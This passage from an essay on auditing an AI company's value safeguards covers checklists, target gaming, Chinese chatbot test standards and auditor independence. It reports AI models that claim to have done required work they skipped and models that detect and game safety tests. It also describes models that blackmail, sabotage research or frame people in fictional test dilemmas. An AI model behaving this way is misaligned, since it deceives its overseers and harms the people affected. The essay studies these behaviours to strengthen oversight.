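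Comparing tasks is more useful to an auditor. When Shin asked the models to hide personal information before analysing a document, they did so in only 4% of sessions, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. But when Shin asked them to write down a reason for each decision, they did so in 97%. Surgical teams have likewise ticked off checklist steps that they skipped. If these models had run Norwell's safeguard, the auditor could have expected them to write down all their reasons but do little else that it required.

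Shin then tested whether people could tell from the text alone if a model had followed the procedure. Nine volunteers read what the models had written in 29 sessions, without the logs. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of the sessions, but most of the volunteers failed to recognise any of them. AI judges did somewhat better, with the best reaching 60% accuracy, while automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate. The volunteers were not experts, and an experienced auditor might do better. Still, their mistake suggests that a suspicious reader of AI-written files may reject honest ones.

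Shin also offers two proofs, which are sound but establish less than Shin suggests. The first notes that developers often reward a model for its text without looking at its actions. Two models can then earn the same reward while one does the work and the other skips it, so training doesn't favour the honest one. This makes a gap between text and actions likely, whereas Shin claims it is inevitable. The second proof shows that if part of a model's behaviour leaves no trace in a text, no reader, human or machine, can recover it from that text. But behaviour often does leave traces. A model that never opened a file may describe things that aren't in it, and Shin planted errors in the files partly for this reason.

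Norwell's auditor could do the same. Suppose an AI agent is asked to read all 5,000 comments from the consultation and summarise the main objections. Before it starts, she could add ten invented comments written as if the question were about withdrawing treatment, and ask the agent to list every respondent who misunderstood the question. If it read only every tenth comment, it would find about one of the ten, even if it reported reading them all. She would have to remove the invented comments before anyone counted the results. She should also get the tool-call log directly from the system, preferably in a copy that Norwell's staff can't edit.

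### A documented case of mass-produced reports

The best-documented recent case of mass-produced compliance reports involves Delve, an American start-up that promised to use AI to get companies through security audits quickly. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts Delve's valuation at $300 million. Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how well a company protects data. Large businesses often ask for one before buying software.

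In *Delve*, published in March 2026 under the name DeepDelver, an anonymous former client accused the company of faking these reports. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. In the 259 reports that were supposed to test a client's controls over a period of months, the auditors' conclusions were identical, with the same word missing. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its business.

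Delve's founders deny the allegations and, according to The Tech, called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve's chief executive had earlier described the leaked documents as drafts. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university site summarising a TechCrunch report, the company said that its templates were only starting points, removed some audit firms from its network, and offered clients free re-audits. Its chief executive also admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Using a template is not fraud in itself, since honest auditors reuse standard wording all the time, but a verdict written before the description of the company is much harder to defend.

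DeepDelver complains that the product contained almost no AI. The reports came from a template, which investigators could show by searching for one sentence. But a language model could have written 494 different versions, in which case the same search would have found nothing.

The facts in the reports would have looked odd even if the sentences had been reworded. All 259 of the longer reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles during the period. If only one company in fifty normally makes such a change in that time, the chance that all 259 statements were true is 0.98^259, or about 0.5%. A careful forger could invent a few resignations, but would then have to invent the people who resigned, and an auditor could try to telephone them.

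American accountants have begun to look for this pattern when their firms review one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance that their professional body issued to these reviewers in May 2026. According to the guidance, a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. Reviewers who suspect it may pick about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests count against the firm. Reviewers also ask whether the firm could reasonably have done the work in the time it took.

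The question about time will likely remain useful as AI gets better at varying its prose. If Norwell's reviewer approved nine consultations between two and three o'clock on a Friday, she did not read them, however thoughtful her comments are. The auditor could also compare all 12 records on contested questions. If each one raises a single mild objection and disposes of it in the next paragraph, the auditor should ask the reviewer to describe one of the objections from memory.

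## Checking whether a followed procedure achieves its purpose

Even if Norwell's records pass all of these checks, the safeguard could still have failed, because the assistant may have shaped the respondents' views months earlier. To detect means-ends decoupling, an auditor has to find out whether the procedure affected the result its designers wanted. Medical researchers have tried to do this for the surgical safety checklist and still disagree about the answer, although deaths are much easier to count than influence.

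### Checklists and surgical deaths

The World Health Organization introduced its surgical checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, team members confirm who the patient is, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that they have counted the sponges.

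Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. They also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. The share of patients for whom staff took all six rose from 34% to 57%.

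The researchers tracked the steps as well as the deaths, which gave them some idea of why patients did better. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist worked as intended. But at another hospital, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped there in ways the researchers didn't measure, perhaps by getting people to talk to each other. Or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

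Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical safety checklist within a few years. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, across more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet after June 2010 the province's hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

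The checklist may still have saved lives. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption. The study's margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything like the near-halving of 2009.

### Two explanations for the Ontario result

Surgical teams in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the steps, or they may have done all the steps and the checklist doesn't help much. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a later article by the same researchers, gives both possibilities in its subtitle, "Overpromised or Underdelivered". A regulator needs to know which explanation is right. Training and observation would help teams that skip steps, but if the checklist itself is useless, stricter enforcement only produces more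 useless work, which is one half of the trade-off that Wijen describes.

There are good reasons to doubt the reported figures. Hospitals supplied them, and a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) summarises a sceptical editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital staff said people marked the checklist as complete when it was not.

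In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared patients' records with video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. Staff had completed 89% of the items on the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item on the video only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the others silently. But the checklist exists largely to make people say these things to each other. Everyone in the room had agreed to be recorded, so ordinary practice may be worse.

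To learn whether a surgical checklist saves lives, researchers need to know what happens to patients when teams really use it. Observations from one operating room in Denmark can't show what happened in Ontario a decade earlier, and finding a checklist half finished doesn't prove that finishing it would save lives.

Comparing operations in which staff completed the checklist with operations in which they didn't can mislead, because the two groups of patients may have faced different risks to begin with. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations. Compared with patients from before the checklist was introduced, patients with a fully completed checklist had 77% lower odds of death, but those whose checklist staff had not completed at all had 57% higher odds. Going without a checklist is unlikely to explain the increase,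 since the earlier patients had none either. A more likely explanation is that teams skipped the checklist in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the checklist at random. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues drew lots to set the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff used all three parts. That figure excludes 820 operations where staff used only some or none of the checklist, so it could mislead in the same way as the Dutch comparison. With those operations included, complications still fell to about 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been due to chance.

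Five specialties are very few to randomise, and the mix of operations differed before and after the checklist was introduced. Orthopaedic operations rose from a third of the total to more than half. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a benefit.

A follow-up at one of the two hospitals, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), measured the care patients received as well as their infections. When staff used the whole checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, the use of warming blankets rose from 35.3% to 42.4%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. This is better evidence that the checklist works than a fall in infections alone, because antibiotics and warming both plausibly prevent infection. But each reached only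 seven to nine more patients in every hundred, which seems too few to explain why infections fell by about half, so something else must have helped as well.

The Norwegian results suggest that a checklist helps when hospitals introduce it carefully, so Ontario's poor result is probably due in part to teams ticking boxes without doing the checks. But Ontario's death rate was already half that of the eight hospitals in 2009, which left the checklist fewer deaths to prevent. Nobody recorded on any scale what Ontario's teams did in the operating room, so it's unclear how much box-ticking contributed. Scotland's national results don't settle the question either. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* cites a study that found surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among other patients. However, Scotland introduced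 the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, which may account for much of the fall.

### A majority that depends on heavy users

Norwell's auditor has a harder job than these researchers, because no hospital register records whose opinion an AI has changed. But suppose the survey firm asked people how often they use the assistant. Of the 5,000 respondents, 2,000 are heavy users, and 62% of them, or 1,240 people, back the new guidance on assisted dying. The survey found 2,700 supporters altogether, so the other 3,000 respondents include

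2,700 − 1,240 = 1,460 supporters, or 48.7%.

Without the heavy users, there is no clear majority for the change. The margin of error for the remaining 3,000 is about 1.8 points, so they could be narrowly for or against it. The 13-point gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

An auditor who concluded that the assistant had persuaded the heavy users would repeat the mistake of the Dutch comparison. People choose how much to use an assistant, and those who use it a lot may have differed from everyone else to begin with.

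Religion alone could produce these figures. Suppose that 70% of non-religious respondents and 30% of religious ones support the change, whether or not they have used the assistant. If 1,600 of the heavy users are non-religious and 400 are religious, they include 1,120 + 120 = 1,240 supporters. If the other 3,000 people are 1,400 non-religious and 1,600 religious, they include 980 + 480 = 1,460. These totals match the survey exactly without the assistant having influenced anyone.

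The auditor can check for this by comparing heavy users with other people of the same religion, age and education. If the gap disappears, she has much less reason to suspect the assistant. If it remains, she still can't be sure, because heavy users may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. For example, somebody who has watched a parent die slowly may support assisted dying and also discuss it a lot with an AI.

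### Stronger tests of influence

The easiest of the better tests is to repeat the decision without the doubtful answers. Haynes and colleagues similarly reran their analysis without each hospital in turn, and found that no single hospital accounted for the improvement. Norwell's auditor could leave out the heavy users and recount in an afternoon. If 56% of the other respondents had backed the change, she would not have needed to worry about what had shaped the heavy users' opinions. But only 48.7% did, so the decision depends on the heavy users.

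However, this test can wrongly cast doubt on a sound majority. In the example about religion, leaving out the heavy users also removes more than half of the non-religious respondents. If the auditor weights the remaining 3,000 people so that religious and non-religious views count in the same proportions as in the full sample, support returns to 54%. She should report both figures. The test also misses people who rarely use the assistant but hear it quoted at home, and Norwell could hardly exclude two-fifths of the public routinely.

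She would learn more from a record of what the same people thought before they used the assistant. Suppose an older survey had asked all 5,000 respondents about assisted dying, and the people who later became heavy users were already 60% in favour. Their support has risen by only two points, or 40 people, and a majority of respondents would still be in favour without those 40. If the later heavy users were instead 50% in favour, their support has risen by 12 points, or 240 people, while support among everyone else has hardly moved. Without those 240, overall support would be 49.2%.

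Norwell would have to pay for such a survey before it knew which moral questions it would later want to settle, and then keep in touch with people who move house or lose interest. Even a good record can mislead. A television drama about a terminally ill woman might have changed the heavy users' opinions more than other people's, perhaps because they are younger and more of them watched it. And many people started using AI assistants years ago, so an assistant may already have influenced what looks like their earlier opinion.

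Randomised access would control for the television drama, because chance would spread its viewers evenly. Norwell could pick half of a group of users at random and, for six months, have the assistant answer their questions about assisted dying with only a list of outside sources. The other half would use it as usual. The survey firm would then ask both halves the same question, and any difference beyond chance would be due to the assistant.

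A ten-point shift among heavy users, or 200 people, would wipe out Norwell's majority. The trial would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, and nearly 10,000 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a two-point shift.

Six months may be too short, though. If the assistant changes opinions over several years, the trial will measure only part of the effect. It also can't undo any earlier effect on heavy users. Norwell could recruit new users instead, but they may respond differently from people who consult the assistant every day. Participants who get only the list may also ask a rival's assistant, or a friend who got the full answers, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

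Norwell would also face an ethical problem, because it would be experimenting on people's views about death, and some of those people might be dying. It should ask for their consent, but people who know that researchers are studying their opinions may guard them more closely, much as surgical teams may take more care when they know they are in a study. The Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist everywhere in a random order, so no one was permanently denied it. Norwell could also release a new version of the assistant region by region in a random order. That would measure the new version's influence, but not that of the version people were using before the consultation.

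### Whether there is any uninfluenced opinion to compare with

All these tests compare people who have had more contact with the assistant to people who have had less. A critic could object that neither group holds a neutral opinion, since people get their views on assisted dying from parents, priests, newspapers and films. If an opinion influenced by a priest counts as the public's own, it seems arbitrary to discount one influenced by an AI.

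The value safeguard is there to stop Norwell from using the assistant's own effect on the public as independent evidence for what the assistant should value. This doesn't require finding out what the public would think if nobody had influenced it, which the objection rightly says no survey can do and which would be meaningless for an auditor to promise. Courts handle witnesses in a similar way. Lawyers accept that every witness has a lifetime of influences, but they object if the side that called her told her what to say.

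The tests don't need an uninfluenced group either. The Norwegian trial compared surgery with the checklist to the surgery those hospitals already did, which was far from perfect. A trial at Norwell would likewise compare the assistant with a specific alternative, such as a list of sources. The result depends on the alternative, so the auditor should say which comparison she made and why. For example, an assistant might shift opinion a good deal compared with no answer but not at all compared with an ordinary web search.

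She also can't treat every shift as damage. Some people may have opposed assisted dying because they thought it meant withdrawing treatment without consent, then changed their minds when the assistant explained the difference, which most of us would call learning. The survey could include a few factual questions to find out how common this was, but somebody would still have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

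The objection will become more serious with time. As more people use AI assistants, those who don't will be fewer and less like everyone else, and even they will hear an assistant's arguments from friends and in the news. Norwell can still record what people today think about questions its assistant has not yet taken a side on, but it won't be able to collect that record in five years.

With only the present survey, Norwell's auditor could report that the majority depends on heavy users, that religion may or may not explain why they differ from other residents, and that no one recorded their earlier views. She could not confirm the reviewer's certification that the assistant had no part in producing the majority. The reviewer would do better to certify how large a shift among heavy users would eliminate the majority, since anyone with the data can check that. Norwell's 54% would still be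 a majority after a shift of nine points among heavy users, but not after ten.

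## Keeping audit criteria from becoming the target

A regulator who liked the reviewer's new certificate might soon set a pass mark for it, such as requiring every majority to survive a 15-point shift among heavy users. Norwell's majority would fail, because a 10-point shift, or 200 of the 2,000 heavy users, would wipe it out. But Norwell could redefine a heavy user as someone who opens the assistant every day instead of every week. If only 800 respondents met the new definition, 200 people would be a quarter of them, and the majority would survive any shift smaller than 25 points. Norwell would then pass, although the assistant's influence had not changed.

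### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. Central banks had found that the money supply moved in step with other parts of the economy, but the relationship broke down when they tried to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes Goodhart's law that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, when she was writing about audits of British universities.

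The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further in "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change", a paper from the same decade as Goodhart's. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid a contractor according to pupils' test results, and the contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

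Goodhart's law describes how a number stops being informative once it becomes a target. Campbell's law also covers the damage that chasing the number can do to the work itself. Norwell's new definition of a heavy user would make the number uninformative but wouldn't damage the work. If Norwell instead passed the audit by barring heavy users from its consultations, it would also ignore two-fifths of the people it had meant to consult.

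### How a score draws effort away from the work

Staff can neglect important work to raise a score without cheating. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 paper on employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the employer pays more for a measured task, employees do more of it and, when tasks compete for their time, less of the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on teaching children to think. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary, as long as employees will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

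Suppose Norwell's values assurance office has 100 staff-days to prepare for an audit. It can spend them on paperwork, such as tidying provenance records, or on substantive work, such as finding out how the survey firm recruited people. A day of paperwork adds 1 point to the audit score. A day of substantive work adds only 0.2, because the auditor seldom notices it. The office therefore gains 0.8 points for each day it moves from substantive work to paperwork.

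Suppose the auditor also telephones respondents and checks the raw data, both without notice. Good recruitment now affects the audit result, so a day of substantive work is worth 1.2 points, and the office loses 0.2 points for every day it moves from that work to paperwork.

| Days on paperwork | Days on substance | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
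| 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

An office that cared only about its score would switch from doing only paperwork to doing none. Real offices would change less abruptly, because the first few days of either kind of work usually achieve the most. The auditor also needs some records to work from. If she required 20 days' worth, the best score would be 20 + (80 × 1.2) = 116.

The check doesn't have to happen every year. If there is a one in four chance of it each year, a day spent on substance has to earn four points when the check happens, which adds one point on average. But if somebody tells Norwell which year to expect it, the office will go back to paperwork in the other years.

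### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each National Health Service (NHS) organisation in England a published star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror". They compare it to Soviet central planning and describe three kinds of gaming that were common there.

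Ratchet effects occur when planners base next year's target on this year's result, so managers hold back. A wise Soviet director was said to fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%. Threshold effects occur when everyone's performance moves towards the target, including that of people who had been exceeding it. Output distortion occurs when people neglect whatever has no target.

English managers gamed their targets in other ways. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients could no longer book an appointment further ahead than that. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that 25 people had lost vision over two years as a result. In 2002 the Audit Commission, then the public spending watchdog, checked waiting-list data at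 41 hospital trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three.

A met target can mean that all is well, that unmeasured care has got worse, that staff have met the target without serving its purpose, or that the data are false. Bevan and Hood point out that the government can't tell which from the figure alone.

But patients did wait less. The government cut the longest permitted wait for planned hospital care from 18 months in 2000 to six in 2005. Ambulance services in every UK country had the same target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England tied the target to published ratings, and only England met it. Wales stayed at around 50%, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a shorter article by Bevan and Hood. Bevan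 later defended targets in a published debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that they had really improved care.

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the rule that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. Graham Cookson, however, found that waiting-time targets reduced waits but worsened other measures such as readmission rates, according to *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics. When New Zealand set a six-hour emergency target, Tenbensel and colleagues found widespread gaming in at least four health districts. Some hospitals moved patients to short-stay units that existed only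 in name, and others stopped the clock.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers looked for different kinds of harm. Kelman and Friedman tested for side effects of one emergency target, while the patients in Bristol were harmed by a target for something else. A hospital can also treat people much faster and still cheat a little.

The kind of measure also matters. Patients care about the wait itself, so a hospital that really shortens it has helped them. Bevan and Hood call measures this good "dials" and poorer ones "tin openers", because the poorer ones only show an inspector where to look. The way the government applied pressure probably mattered too. Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* credits much of the improvement to extra money and practical help, and blames threats and public shaming for the gaming and bullying.

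An auditor at Norwell can measure the assistant's behaviour fairly directly by counting how often it takes a side on assisted dying. Her indicators of whether respondents' opinions are independent can at best show her where to investigate further. I expect a numerical target for the assistant's behaviour to do some good, but I expect a target for independence to lead people to redefine "heavy user" to meet it.

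### China's pass marks for model answers

The assessment that chatbots must pass before release in China is the clearest example of a numerical target for an AI's values. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires developers to compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to invading privacy. They must then put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

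Two smaller sets, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses at the right times. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer even though they touch on delicate subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups or history. The developer tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a model that refuses everything will fail. Developers must update all the questions at least once a month.

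The same company writes the questions, trains the model and marks the answers, which is an obvious weakness. The standard suggests training a model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again, but its instructions for compiling the official test questions don't include keeping the two sets separate. A company could therefore train its model on the questions used to test it.

Chinese regulators supplement that exam with their own tests before release, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of a 2024 draft of the rules. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial officials often expect more than the minimum.

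Preparing for regulatory review has become a business. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student start-up and contacted vendors on the shopping site Taobao, who offered to write the official filing for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to finish the documents in 15 working days and give a full refund if the regulator rejected them, but the start-up would have to handle the model itself. Other agencies prepare the chatbot for testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. The *Journal* also reported, according to ChinaTalk, that companies run through 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

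The Chinese government wants chatbots to refuse certain questions, so a company that trains its model to refuse them in thousands of different wordings isn't necessarily evading the rules. It has probably given the government what it wanted. The risk comes from what the questions leave out. Bit Wise points out that the tests in the draft use plain questions and answers and don't try to trick the model, so a model could pass and still discuss a banned subject with someone who claimed to be researching foreign misinformation. In practice, commercial Chinese chatbots resist such simple tricks, and their developers also monitor what users type.

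Outsiders can seldom judge how well any of this works. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that researchers examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested the rest privately. Tests anywhere can also mislead because models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

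### Training a model on cases like the test

Anthropic has measured the effect of training a model on scenarios very close to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.

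Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. An auditor who had only this test would think the problem was almost solved.

Goodhart's law evidently applies to AI models as well as to people. Training on cases like those in a blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

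The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations weren't much like the test, where the AI itself is tempted. Yet a model trained on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

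Shin's experiments give some reason to be wary, because the models wrote down reasons for their decisions far more reliably than they did the work. But Kutasov and colleagues scored what the model did in each dilemma, so saying the right things would not have been enough to pass.

Anthropic's results come mostly from smaller models at a single company, and its researchers don't fully understand why the method works. Related research is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which values document they had first read about. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI tested documents, not advice, so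 this doesn't contradict Anthropic's main result, but it suggests that developers can't yet count on good reasons carrying over.

An auditor should ask Norwell whether it trained the assistant on anything resembling her questions, and keep some questions that Norwell has never seen.

### Undisclosed and rotating questions

Suppose she writes 400 moral questions, publishes 200 of them chosen at random, and asks Norwell's next assistant all 400 after it has been trained. If 98% of its answers to the published questions follow Norwell's values document but only 80% of its answers to the others do, she has good evidence that Norwell trained the assistant on the published questions specifically. Because she chose them at random, the two halves should be about equally hard, and an 18-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. If the figures are 98% and 97%, the training has carried over,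 at least to questions of this type.

Keeping audit criteria secret can also change how staff spend their time. In a 2018 paper, the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed that people divide their effort more evenly between two tasks when they don't know which will count for more. But they also bear more risk, because their reward depends partly on luck.

In *Communist AI?*, Davies (2024) relays a *Financial Times* report that a Chinese AI company failed the government's review for reasons that were unclear to it, then passed later after some "guessing and adjusting". A company in this position can't tell whether it has fixed a real fault, and it has nothing specific to appeal against. The auditor can reduce this unfairness by publishing her principles in advance and her questions after she has used them, as exam boards do with past papers.

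Questions are also difficult to keep secret from the company that runs the model, because the auditor normally has to send them to Norwell's computers. If she asks 400 questions 50 times each, Norwell will receive 20,000 messages about morality, which its engineers could easily spot and save. She could spread the messages over many ordinary accounts, or test a copy of the model on a machine that Norwell can't monitor. Or she could assume that every question leaks as soon as she asks it and write new ones for each audit, keeping a few old ones to check whether the new set is harder.

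### Several unlike measures

Adding measures doesn't help much if the same trick can raise every score. The English star ratings used about 50 kinds of target and still suffered from gaming. Bevan and Hood cite Holmström and Milgrom's conclusion that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent it. The Chinese refusal tests are better designed in this respect, because the easiest way to pass one makes a model fail the other.

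Norwell's auditor could combine the survey firm's raw data, interviews with respondents and changes in the assistant's answers. If a fake consultation has an even chance of getting past each check, and the checks are independent, it has a one in eight chance of getting past all three. If she instead examined three documents from the values assurance office, its chance might still be close to one in two, because whoever forged one document could forge the others.

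Requiring developers to pass several independent checks can also fail honest companies. A developer with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent checks has a 73% chance of passing them all. Treating a single failure as a reason to investigate would be fairer than failing the developer automatically, but somebody would then have to decide how to interpret the findings.

### Broad standards and judgement

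Lawyers and companies often distrust that sort of discretion and prefer precise rules because they expect inspectors to apply them more consistently. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite tested this belief by comparing nursing home inspection in the United States and Australia. American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to enforce, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards that sound very subjective, such as whether a home felt homelike.

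The Australian ratings were more consistent. When an independent inspector also rated a sample of Australian homes, the ratings closely matched the official team's. The Braithwaites call this the reliability paradox. Each precise rule may be easy to apply, but it takes hundreds of them to cover what one broad standard covers, and nobody can check hundreds of rules in one visit. Inspectors therefore check the ones they happen to know or care about. One might spend the morning in the kitchen and another with the medicine records, and they could reach different verdicts on the same home without either misapplying a rule. Australian inspectors had few enough standards to consider them all, and they talked to residents and staff and argued among themselves before settling on a rating.

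The two countries differed in many other ways, including how readily nursing homes went to court, so the number of rules can't explain everything. Australia replaced this system in the late 1990s. A royal commission on Australian aged care called its 2019 interim report *Neglect*. That is little evidence about the 31 standards, but it suggests that a good method of inspection can be lost.

An auditor of AI values would have a harder job than those inspectors, who could smell a badly run home and had experienced colleagues to learn from. Before trusting her judgement, the regulator could have two auditors separately assess Norwell's 12 records on contested questions. If each approved nine, they would agree on seven or eight by chance, so agreement on eight would be no reason to trust them. Even agreement on all 12 would show only that they were consistent, because both might have believed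 the reviewer's certificate.

| Defence | Price in fairness | Price in predictability | Price in money and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed questions | A developer can't challenge a badly worded question until it is too late | It knows the principles but not how the auditor will test them | Low at first, but one leak can make the whole set useless |
| Rotating questions | Some developers will get a harder set than others | Small, if the auditor publishes old questions | She has to write and try out new questions for every audit |
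| Several unlike measures | Honest developers have more chances to fail | Small, if she publishes how much each measure counts | She needs several sources of evidence, some of them outside the company |
| Broad standards | The verdict may depend on which auditor a developer gets | High until there are past decisions to consult | Experienced auditors and long visits |

Norwell's regulator could combine these measures without great expense. It could publish one broad standard, that a majority must not depend on the assistant's influence. It could also release half of the test questions and withhold the rest, and pay for a second auditor only on contested moral questions. An auditor applying the broad standard could reject Norwell's new definition of a heavy user, but she would have to give the company written reasons and a chance to appeal.

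## Giving auditors reasons to report truthfully

Even an auditor who draws her own sample, telephones the respondents and keeps her questions secret can leave the worst finding out of her report. She has a motive to do so if Norwell chose her, pays her and can replace her next year, as employers can under New York's hiring law. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies lose that power over their auditors.

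### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

The rules are strict on paper. An audit team needs four people with particular degrees, and it may audit at most 15 factories a year. A firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. Regulators, auditors and factory managers all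 told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the pollution board barely looked at them.

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues enrolled all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lottery, and the factory had to accept the result.
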